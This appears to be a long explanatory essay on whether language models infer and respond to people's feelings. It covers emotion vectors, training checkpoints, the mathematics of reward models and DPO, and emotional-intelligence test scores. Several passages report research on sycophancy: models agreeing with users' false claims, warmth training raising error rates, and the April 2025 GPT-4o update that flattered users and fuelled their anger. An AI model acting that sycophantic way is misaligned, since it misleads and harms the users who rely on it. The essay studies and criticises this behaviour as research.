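The encyclopedia makes this unusually easy because the author's type is nearly the only thing to learn. His account mentions emotion only in a footnote, as one of the hidden influences on text that he leaves out for simplicity. Emotion would be a natural addition, though feelings change more quickly than an encyclopedist's beliefs, and people often have several at once.

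Andreas also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues with two language models trained on ordinary text. The researchers could tell from a model's activations for the word "beaker" whether a beaker in a set of laboratory instructions was full or empty, even where the text only implied it. When they edited the activations to represent the beaker as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour from it. This is closer to inferring an unstated feeling than the encyclopedia example is, though people can have reasons to hide their feelings.

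He stresses that such experiments reveal only small parts of an agent's state, and that models often fail to keep a person consistent. In one of his examples, written by a version of GPT-3, the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her as a child. The passage sounds like grief, though the two memories can't both be true of one person. Newer models rarely make such obvious mistakes, but the example shows that a model can learn the language of a feeling before it can keep track of the person who has it.

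### Simulators, and whose feelings matter

Some writers on AI safety describe language models as simulators. In their view, a base model has learned to continue many kinds of text, so it can write like many kinds of people without sharing their goals. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes ChatGPT as a GPT model simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant, and credits the idea to the blogger Nostalgebraist.

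The simulator account helps separate the model from the characters whose words it produces, but it doesn't explain how the model produces those words. Even the lookup table of comforting replies could be said to simulate a kind person. We would still have to look inside a model that writes convincingly as an upset person to find out whether it has represented that person's feelings.

Several people's feelings may matter for predicting one piece of text. Suppose a novelist in an excellent mood is writing a letter from a grieving widow to a bank, followed by the bank clerk's reply. To predict the letter, a model needs to track the widow's grief, and the novelist's good mood is almost irrelevant. To predict the reply, it needs to track what the clerk has noticed and whether the clerk cares. A model that attributed the grief to the novelist or the clerk would make worse predictions.

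A chatbot's task is similar to predicting the clerk's reply, because the user has already written a message and the model has to produce somebody else's words. The user's feelings help with this only to the extent that people in the training data responded to such feelings, and often they didn't. Most of the volunteers' replies that Sharma and colleagues scored contained no interpretation of the other person's experience. A perfect predictor of those replies would usually leave it out too, however well it understood the person in distress.

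Pretraining therefore rewards a model more for understanding feelings than for responding to them kindly. If the training data includes a forum where strangers mock anyone who is upset, a model can predict their replies better by recognising who is upset, and it will then write mockery. Like the manipulator, such a model would satisfy all three conditions.

### What an ideal predictor would keep track of

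It is possible to work out exactly what an ideal predictor needs to know, provided that the source of the text is simple enough. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this for artificial sources that have a few hidden states and produce one token at a time. The predictor never observes the hidden state. It can only maintain a belief state, a list of the probabilities of each hidden state given the tokens so far. After each new token *x*, it should update the list as follows:

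*η*′ = *ηT*<sup>(*x*)</sup> / (*ηT*<sup>(*x*)</sup>**1**)

Here *η* is the old belief state and *η*′ is the new one. The table *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> gives, for every pair of hidden states, the probability that a source in the first state produces *x* and moves to the second. The **1** is a column of ones, so the bottom of the fraction is a total, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

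For the writer who says "whatever", the two products are 0.05 for calm and 0.25 for upset. Dividing each by their total, 0.30, gives 0.17 and 0.83, as before. The writer's mood never changes in that example, but the table can also handle an upset writer who calms down after venting.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, which use the same basic design as modern language models, to predict tokens from such sources. They tested whether linear regression, which only multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds them up, could recover the ideal belief state. For one source with three hidden states, the ideal belief states formed an intricate fractal when plotted, and the researchers found nearly the same pattern in the transformer's activations. The pattern became clearer as training reduced the loss. It disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, so it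 was not just an artifact of the regression.

Another source produced two random bits and then a third that depended on both. Many of its belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token, so a model that only had to predict that token could merge them. The transformer represented them separately. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the ideal belief states (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.31). Keeping the states distinct was useful because the differences between them affected later tokens. Similarly, a character's resentment might not affect the next sentence of a story but could strongly affect a dinner party two pages later.

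These results make the argument from prediction more precise, but they also show its limits. Shai and colleagues point out that someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the second source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. A low loss therefore does not determine how a model stores information. The transformers trained in the ordinary way happened to store it in a form that is easy to read, and larger models may or may not do the same with feelings. If a simple probe found no sign of an emotion, the model might still represent it in another way.

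The hidden states that matter for prediction need not correspond to human emotions. Infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same pattern of tokens, so an ideal predictor only has to distinguish between earlier passages that lead to different continuations. If envy and resentment led to exactly the same text, separating them would not improve its predictions. It might also have several states for what people call "upset", because an upset barrister and an upset teenager write very differently.

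Shai and colleagues suggest that a model has to work out both what kind of user it is reading and what state that user is in. A teenager who says "whatever" in every conversation may be happy, while the same word from a normally chatty aunt would be worrying. This example assumes we already know how each person usually talks. A model would have to infer that too, which might be most of the difficulty in practice.

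The experiments were also very small. The artificial sources had three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens, while modern models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. For natural language, the ideal belief state would be much too large to fit in a model's activations, so a model would have to compress it. We can't determine from the theory whether the compressed version would keep information about the user's feelings. The researchers also didn't test whether their transformers update beliefs by anything like the rule above.

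Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current and upcoming text, and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of how any one person feels. The model may be able to recover a person's feelings when needed, because attention lets it draw on its activations at earlier tokens. For example, if a user mentions being evicted and then asks for a pasta recipe, the representation of distress could fade during the recipe and return when the user asks where to cook it.

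### Feelings that people hide or perform

The first premise is true of many feelings but not all. Someone who badly needs a job may write the same cheerful application as someone who is only curious about it. If their texts never differ, a model cannot reduce its loss by telling the two people apart. Conversely, companies often write that they are "thrilled to announce" routine changes, such as a new parking policy, and a model can best predict the rest of the announcement by treating the phrase as a convention.

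Prediction therefore rewards a model for tracking the feelings that show up in text, including feigned ones. Tracking hidden feelings helps when the text later reveals them. A diarist might write, "I told him it was fine. I cried in the car." A model that inferred from the first sentence that the diarist might be upset would assign a higher probability to the second. Novelists often reveal hidden feelings too, since they can report what a character feels as well as what the character says. A model may therefore learn more about concealment from a large collection of text than from transcripts of ordinary conversation.

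A fictional character who says "I'm fine" is rarely fine, because the writer would otherwise have had little reason to include the line, but people who type it to a chatbot often mean it. A model that had learned about hidden feelings mainly from fiction might infer them too often. Pretraining would correct this mistake only where the text later showed what the person felt, and many real conversations never show it.

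### Evidence from training checkpoints

If predicting text teaches models about feelings, signs of this should appear during pretraining. Researchers can look for these signs in checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, but few developers publish them.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied checkpoints of CrystalCoder, an open model with about seven billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the researchers derived a direction in the model's activations for each of six emotions and used it to steer the model. ChatGPT rated how strongly the replies expressed the emotion. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, and then its effect rose sharply. Before then, the model could express anger if the prompt called for it.

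Steering towards fear also began to work relatively early, while steering towards surprise, disgust and sadness began to work later and gave weaker results. This is evidence that a model doesn't acquire a general notion of emotion all at once, although some of the difference could come from how well the researchers' example scenarios captured each feeling.

The checkpoints reflect more than text prediction, because she and colleagues first tuned each one briefly on dialogues. Without this tuning, the models gave unusable replies. In one example, an untuned checkpoint responded to the message "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore!!!!" with a notice about a new album by a band from New Zealand. A tuned one replied, "Thank you for the compliment!", so the tuning had taught it to answer but evidently not to recognise an insult.

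That exchange also illustrates an ability the experiment didn't test. A chatbot needs to recognise when a user is angry, and usually should not become angry itself. She and her colleagues measured only whether they could make a model write angrily. A model might be able to do that without recognising a user's anger, or recognise the anger without being able to write angrily.

The 68% figure may also depend as much on the method as on the model. She and colleagues steered every checkpoint with the same multiplier. If the typical size of a model's activations changes during training, that multiplier gives a relatively larger push at some checkpoints than at others. They also anchored the rating scale by counting the finished chat model's steered reply as a 10.

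*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, a later study by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), avoids the first of these problems and finds a much earlier start, though for character traits. The researchers looked for persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to traits, at 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous). They did not tune the checkpoints on dialogue, and adapted the task to base models by having them continue descriptions of a character called Alex. When they added a vector to the activations to steer the model, they scaled it to the activations' typical size, which they found to vary substantially during pretraining.

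Persona vectors worked after 0.22% of pretraining. They might exist even earlier, but the method can't detect them until a model can write coherent text in character, which the first checkpoints could not do. As with She's emotions, the traits developed at different times. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the researchers found persona vectors at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

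The early vectors roughly resembled the final ones, with a cosine similarity that started at about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). They could still steer the post-trained OLMo model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that these representations originate in pretraining and probably form because they help predict the next token.

None of the four traits is an emotion, so the study supports the argument from prediction only indirectly. It shows that predicting text can give a model usable representations of what people are like very early in training, with no feedback from raters. It would be odd if the same process produced a direction for cruelty and nothing for anger. But a trait can affect everything a character does, which gives a model many chances to learn it, whereas a feeling may last only a few sentences. Even the base models' sycophantic text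 rarely validated anyone's emotions, although sycophancy is the trait that sounds closest to responding to someone's feelings. The situations in the prompts may partly explain this.

The gap between 0.22% and 68% is hard to interpret because the two groups studied different models, looked for different things and adjusted their steering differently. Steering also shows only when a direction can control a model's writing, and the model may have begun to represent the emotion much earlier. To learn when models begin to infer feelings, researchers could test untuned checkpoints on pairs of near-identical stories that imply different emotions.

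## What training on human feedback changes

A model can learn from human text how people write when they are upset and how others reply, whether kindly or not. Training on human feedback then makes the model more likely to give the replies that raters prefer. This rewards the model for understanding a particular user only if raters prefer replies that fit that user over replies that would sound kind to anyone.

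### From comparisons to a reward

Developers call the model that predicts raters' choices a reward model. It is usually a language model altered to produce a single score. If *x* is the message and *y* is a reply, the score is *r*(*x*, *y*). Developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

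*P*(A preferred to B) = *σ*(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Because only the gap matters, the comparisons can't show whether either reply was good, and a rater given two replies that misread the user still has to choose one.

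Next, the developers tune the language model to write replies that score well. If they did nothing else, the model might drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The tuned model should maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*))

over many messages and its own replies to them. Here *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being tuned gives reply *y* to message *x*, and *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the starting model, which has usually had some training on example conversations. The number *β* sets the price of departing from the starting model.

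For each message, the best possible solution is

*π*\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to add up to 1. This is the optimum because the quantity to maximise equals a constant minus *β* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *π* and *π*\*. That divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical.

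The optimum multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With *β* = 0.5, a reply that scores one point more than another becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to it as it was before. A reply that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero. In this idealised picture, feedback tuning selects among replies the model could already produce, so any ability to find a fitting reply to an odd message must come from earlier training. Real training only approximates the optimum. It also changes parameters the model uses for every message, so what it learns from one conversation can affect others in ways the formula doesn't describe.

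Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rearranging the optimum gives the reward as *β* log(*π*\*(*y*|*x*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)), plus a term that is the same for every reply to a message and therefore cancels out in comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the raters' choices directly. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, give the resulting loss, which is the average over all pairs of

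−log *σ*(*β* log(*π*(*y*<sub>*w*</sub>|*x*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>*w*</sub>|*x*)) − *β* log(*π*(*y*<sub>*l*</sub>|*x*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>*l*</sub>|*x*)))

where *y*<sub>*w*</sub> is the reply that the rater preferred and *y*<sub>*l*</sub> is the one that lost.

### Reading users or comforting everyone

Suppose that users ask a chatbot what happens during a biopsy. Half of them are upset because they are having one next week, and half are curious because they are revising for an exam. Their messages contain enough clues to tell them apart. To keep the sums short, the chatbot can offer either comfort or information, but not both. If raters want the reply to fit the user, the rewards might be:

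| Reply | Upset user | Curious user |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 1 | 0 |
| Information | 0 | 1 |

A chatbot that comforts upset users and informs curious ones receives an average reward of 1.0, while one that gives everyone the same reply averages 0.5, whichever reply it picks. Training on these rewards therefore strongly favors using what the model can infer about the user.

But raters may simply like comfort. Telling a student that biopsies can feel daunting does little harm, and it sounds considerate. The rewards might then be:

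| Reply | Upset user | Curious user |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Information | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Always offering comfort now earns a reward of 0.85, while comforting upset users and informing curious ones earns 0.8. Comfort is the highest-reward reply to both kinds of user, so tracking their state doesn't increase the reward.

The penalty for leaving the starting model complicates this slightly. If the starting model was equally likely to offer comfort or information, and *β* is 0.5, the optimal model for raters who like comfort comforts 77% of the upset users and 55% of the curious ones. It still treats the two groups differently because comfort scores 0.6 points higher than information for upset users but only 0.1 points higher for curious ones. As *β* falls, both percentages approach 100%.

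| *β* | Upset users comforted | Curious users comforted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 73% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 99% |

When *β* is 1, these percentages match how often the raters themselves prefer comfort. Raters judging replies to the curious users are therefore almost evenly split, at 52% to 48%, but if *β* is low enough, the model gives the slightly preferred kind of reply nearly every time.

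With the penalty included and *β* at 0.5, the best policy that tracks the user's state scores 0.217 higher than the best policy that ignores it if raters want the reply to fit that state, but only 0.014 higher if they like comfort in general. Feedback can therefore reward either tracking the user's state or uniform warmth, depending on what raters like.

A model that responds to every user with the same warmth may still infer how each one feels. It may have learned to make these inferences in pretraining, and rewarding comforting replies doesn't penalize making them. Such a model might meet the conditions of inference and attribution but fail the condition of use, like a counsellor who understands how each client feels but says the same soothing things to all of them.

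### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of what raters reward, is about agreement rather than empathy. (This is Mrinank Sharma; Ashish Sharma led the work on EPITOME.) The study used 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A form of logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices from these features and got 71.3% of held-out choices right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

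No single feature of a response changed its probability of winning a comparison by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favored truthful responses. The data therefore somewhat encouraged sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote messages based on 266 misconceptions and compared replies that corrected the user with persuasive replies that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, though less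 reliably for harder misconceptions. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably came from being persuaded rather than flattered.

Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another version of Claude, two forms of sycophancy decreased. Some forms increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. They note that the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining and training on example conversations probably also contributed.

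In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate cases where agreeing with the user is a fault from cases where it isn't. They used an automated grader on three sets of human comparisons to judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each reply agreed. For each set, they calculated how often people preferred the reply that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

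| Comparisons | Who chose | All claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers imagining they were the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | The users themselves | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, raters only slightly favoured agreement, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. People there strongly preferred replies that agreed with them when they were wrong about morals or relationships. This may be because they were judging replies to their own messages, but they also saw different replies and had different instructions from the raters in the other datasets.

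Users may well be better judges of empathy than onlookers, since they know what they feel. But they also know which replies they would enjoy. A man who has just read his sister's diary may vote for a reply because he felt understood or because he liked being told he was right, and a single vote can't distinguish between these reasons.

Raters who are asked directly about empathy can still reward its conventional wording. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* uses a dataset in which people scored replies as bad (1), okay (2) or good (3). In one example, a user's bag ripped and tacos covered the ground. One person replied "NOT THE TACOS!!!!" and went on to say how frustrating this is when you have the taste for something. That reply received a 1, although the person seems to have understood the situation. GPT-4 replied that it was sorry about the tacos and understood why the user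 would be upset, and its reply received a 3.

The researchers tuned a small Llama model on good replies, then used DPO on pairs in which a language model's reply had scored 3 and a person's had scored 1 or 2. For versions built with improved prompts, language-model judges rated the tuned model's replies more empathetic than the original's over 90% of the time. But because the preferred reply in every pair was the machine's, a model could have learned to favor it from style alone, without connecting either reply to the user's feelings.

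### Training for warmth

Developers can also train directly for a warm manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) studied the side effects in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the replies to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. This is supervised training, with no raters or reward, so it shows the effects of a warm style rather than of human feedback.

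The researchers tested the models on factual questions, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical problems. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The damage was larger when the user was vulnerable or mistaken:

- When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without any personal context.
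- When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.
- When the user stated a false belief and an emotion together, it was 12.1 points.

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap, and admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.23 points. These results suggest that the warm models were not equally warm to everyone. Sad messages made them less accurate, so they were responding to the user's state, or at least to words like "sad", since the users in the test stated their feelings outright. A person who comforts a grieving friend with a falsehood also uses cognitive empathy, but not in a way that benefits the friend.

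Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in the smallest model's score on one test. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations with colder replies, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Asking those two models to be warm, without any further training, also increased their errors, though less consistently. This suggests that the models already associated warmth with going along with people. They could have learned this from human text, earlier post-training or both.

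The study appeared in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Dropping the word "empathetic" from the earlier title was sensible, because the training data taught the models to sound closer to the user, and the study did not test whether they understood the user any better.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar risk when a language model replaces human raters. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write a scoring guide for each. Some of the guides ended up rewarding agreement with the user. The supportiveness guide deducted marks for challenging the user's position, and the social harmony guide gave marks for avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

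The researchers used these guides to train a small Llama model. For each message, the model wrote several replies, a judge scored them, and training made the replies that scored above the group's average more likely. For each value, they also trained a matching model with a guide that favoured the opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained towards the values agreed when they shouldn't have 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained towards the opposites. This gap of 2.95 percentage points had grown steadily from 0.34 at step 10. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

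The model trained towards empathy agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained towards its opposite, as with the other 19 values. But even the model trained away from empathy agreed inappropriately slightly more often than a neutral baseline, which none of the other "opposite" models did. Among twenty values chosen at random, some raised inappropriate agreement relative to their opposites and others lowered it. So a guide that asks for empathy won't necessarily produce a model that flatters, and the result depends a good deal on what the guide counts as empathy.

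### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in ChatGPT when hundreds of millions of people were using it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

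Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a ChatGPT update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that this and other changes weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users in trials liked it.

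The thumbs-up button probably raised the reward for agreeable replies in general. An angry user may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that shares the anger, and users don't return a week later to change the vote if they regret the furious email they sent. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that varied the new reward alone, so the only evidence of how much that change mattered is the company's own account.

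The episode is weak evidence about cognitive empathy. A reply that fuels a user's anger fits the user's feelings in a way that a stock phrase might not, but a model can produce such a reply by endorsing whatever the user has just written, without working out what the user feels.

### Rewarding a change in the user's mood

If ordinary feedback can reward stock warmth, developers could try to reward empathy more precisely. An early attempt, *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024), rewarded T5, an older language model, when its reply showed the same level of empathy as a person's reply to the same message. This discourages the model from expressing more sympathy than a person would. But the model can only learn to be as perceptive as the people it copies, and most volunteers in the EPITOME study left out any interpretation of what the other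 person was going through.

*PERM* (2026) combines a judgement from the perspective of the person seeking support with one from the perspective of the model giving it. The paper argues that a reward based only on the reply leads to generic expressions, while one based only on the user's needs leads to replies that solve the problem coldly. The first claim follows from the formula for the optimum. If the score *r*(*x*, *y*) depends on the reply *y* but not on the message *x*, training raises the odds of the same phrases for everyone.

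*RLVER* (2025) bases the reward on a simulated user's emotions during a conversation. With one training method, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 68.3 for empathetic conversation, or 72.0 if it reasoned in writing before it replied. Its score on an instruction-following test fell slightly, from 70.4 to 68.6. The paper also reports that reasoning first made models better at identifying what was really bothering the user, which is closer to the inference condition than warmth is.

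Of these rewards, a simulated user's mood comes closest to the table in which the reply has to fit. If the simulated user wants practical help, a paragraph of sympathy should leave them no happier, so the model has to find out what they want. However, the simulated user is also software that predicts how a person would react, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit its quirks. Even a perfectly realistic simulated user would not solve a problem that OpenAI discovered with real users, who often cheer up when somebody tells them they are right.

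A stricter reward would depend on empathic accuracy. Before saying anything comforting, the model would infer what the user thinks and feels, and developers would score that inference against the user's own report. This reward would not ensure that the model used the inference in its replies, so developers would still need to reward the replies separately.

### Claude before and after post-training

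Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. They gave both models neutral questions and challenging prompts, such as one from a lonely user who has cut off friends and family in favour of the chatbot. They measured how active each emotion vector was just before the reply.

Across the emotions, readings from the base model and the post-trained model correlated at 0.83 on the neutral prompts and at 0.67 on the challenging ones. Much of the pattern was therefore already there in the base model. The shifts in each emotion's reading after post-training were somewhat larger on the challenging prompts, but they correlated at 0.90 with the shifts on the neutral ones. If post-training made the model more "reflective" when a user was in trouble, it generally did so when the user asked an ordinary question too.

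This suggests that post-training mostly changed the Assistant's tone and did not teach it a new way of distinguishing between users. If training lowers "exuberant" by the same amount for everybody, its level still differs as much between a bereaved user and a delighted one. But the readings come from just before the reply starts, so they probably reflect the reply's tone more than the user's feelings. The correlation also compares two broad sets of prompts, so it could hide changes in how the model responds to particular people.

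The replies to the lonely user illustrate that the base model could already recognize what was wrong. Its vectors for "empathetic" and "loving" were highly active, as they were after post-training. It thanked the user for their trust, but it also expressed concern about their isolation and defended the family. The post-trained model opened with its concern and stated it more bluntly.

However, that base model had evidently learned a good deal about AI assistants during pretraining, perhaps including how they talk to distressed users. When asked about being withdrawn from service, it described itself as an AI that Anthropic had created to be helpful, harmless and honest. Some effects of feedback tuning on earlier chatbots may therefore have reached it through its training text, which makes it harder to attribute everything a modern base model does to human writing.

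Sofroniew and colleagues also used the same probes on both models and did not test whether post-training had changed the direction that represents each emotion. If the direction for "playful" had changed, the old probe would detect it less well, and the model would appear less playful than it was. They assume that the directions kept their meaning, and cite other evidence that Claude's representations are stable across post-training. A general change in how the model represents the start of a reply could also have shifted the readings by similar amounts on every prompt, which would inflate the correlation of 0.90 even if emotional tone had not changed.

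In a different family of models, Li and colleagues found that training on example conversations and training with DPO both spread activations more widely across the available dimensions. Both also made the models better on material like their training data but less robust on unfamiliar material. The researchers weren't studying emotion, but their finding gives some reason for caution about expecting feedback to teach a model to understand unusual users.

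### Does feedback make models too positive?

Compared with its base model, Claude had higher readings after post-training for "brooding", "reflective", "gloomy" and "sad", and lower readings for "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic", as well as "spiteful" and "obstinate". This doesn't support the claim, which researchers sometimes make, that RLHF biases models towards positive emotion. When a user called the chatbot basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the post-trained model said the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the Assistant away from both gushing and hostility. Other developers may have trained their models differently.

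Bollepally and colleagues do make the claim, citing *Probing the Inherent Ability of Large Language Models for Generating Empathetic Responses* (Maheswaran, Chua and Desarkar, 2025). According to its abstract, that study tested five open models without asking them to be empathetic. The models used more emotion words than people did and could infer the user's emotional state, but tended to drift away from what the user wanted. The abstract mentions neither a bias towards positive emotion nor a comparison of models before and after RLHF, which would be needed to show that RLHF was responsible.

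Bollepally and colleagues' results seem to show a positive bias at first. They measured how closely their Llama model's activations matched the direction for the user's labeled emotion, and the average match fell from 0.239 for the user's message to 0.125 for the reply. The match rose slightly for grateful users and barely changed for hopeful ones, but it fell by 0.229 for angry users and 0.269 for furious ones. Gratitude was still the closest of the ten emotions in 85% of the replies to grateful users, while devastation was not the closest in any of the replies to devastated users.

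But most people would not want a devastated reply. As the researchers acknowledge, a good listener usually shares a friend's gratitude but stays calm when the friend is furious. They had also told the model to act as a medical assistant, a role unlikely to encourage angry replies, and they tested only the finished model. To find out whether feedback tuning was responsible, someone would have to give the same messages to Llama's base model, and also to people, because human listeners might show the same pattern.

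## What tests of behaviour can show

Researchers often compare models with people by giving both the same task, without looking inside the model. Some ask which emotion or reaction fits a short written story. Others measure empathic accuracy by asking what a real person reported feeling. Others have people rate replies for empathy, often without telling them which came from a model.

Each task gives evidence about different conditions. Choosing an emotion for a character tests inference but hardly tests attribution, because the question usually names the person whose feeling the model has to identify. Comparing the model's answer with a real person's own report tests inference more strictly, because people often feel something other than what a story would lead us to expect. Ratings of replies come closest to testing use, but a rater sees only the finished reply and can't tell whether an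 estimate of the user's feelings shaped it.

### Emotions in written stories

*Heartificial Intelligence* reports tests of eleven models between June and November 2024. One test was the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU), which has 42 short multiple-choice questions. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reprints a question in which an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. The test-taker has to choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

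GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got 80% of the STEU right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 71%, while psychology students at the University of Sydney averaged 71%. Only GPT-4o had a clear lead over the students. The three weakest models scored between 15% and 24%, roughly what guessing would give.

The same three large models got perfect scores on Strange Stories, a test in which test-takers explain misunderstandings, double bluffs, white lies and attempts at persuasion. The human scores came from children, and the highest-scoring group were British eight-year-olds, so the comparison can't show how the models would do against adults.

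The finding that models have less affective empathy than people comes from the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks respondents how often they have certain feelings and reactions. The researchers told the models to answer as if evaluating their own emotional experiences. The large models scored between 12 and 14, compared with about 45 for psychology undergraduates.

Self-report is a doubtful measure for a model, because its answers depend on how it was trained to describe itself. A chatbot that has learned to deny having feelings will get a low score whether or not it has any. It would probably get a high score if the prompt told it to play a compassionate nurse.

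The scores are also odd, because five of the eleven models got 0 out of 64. Half of the questionnaire's 16 statements describe a *lack* of empathy, and the standard scoring reverses them, so a person who answered "never" to everything would get 32. To get 0 under that scoring, a model would have to choose the least empathetic answer to every statement. It seems more likely that the five models refused to answer or that something went wrong with the scoring.

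People's self-reports are imperfect too. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to support a language model that described realistic troubles. Participants reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it. In any case, a low score on the questionnaire would not count against cognitive empathy.

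Schlegel and colleagues tested six models in December 2024 and January 2025, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. Their five tests covered identifying emotions and blends of two emotions, and choosing good ways to handle one's own or somebody else's feelings. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the original studies of these tests averaged 56%.

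The models' lead depends partly on which people they are compared with. The six models averaged 78% on the STEU, which is 18 points above the Australian undergraduates in Schlegel's comparison but only 7 points above the Sydney psychology students, who took the same test. All these models are now out of date, so the scores show what models could do by early 2025.

### Familiar questions and conventional answers

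The STEU's questions are available online, so models may have seen them during pretraining, perhaps along with the answers. Schlegel's study also used questions about regulating one's own emotions, which are under copyright and which the researchers could not reprint in full. The models averaged 86% on these, higher than their average on the STEU. This is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but it is weak, because the two tests may differ in difficulty and copyrighted text can still end up in training data.

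Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for all five tests. Raters found that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original scenario, and 467 people found the new tests about as hard as the old ones. ChatGPT-4 could evidently invent plausible emotional situations and identify suitable answers. But only people took the new tests, so the results don't show how well models answer unfamiliar questions.

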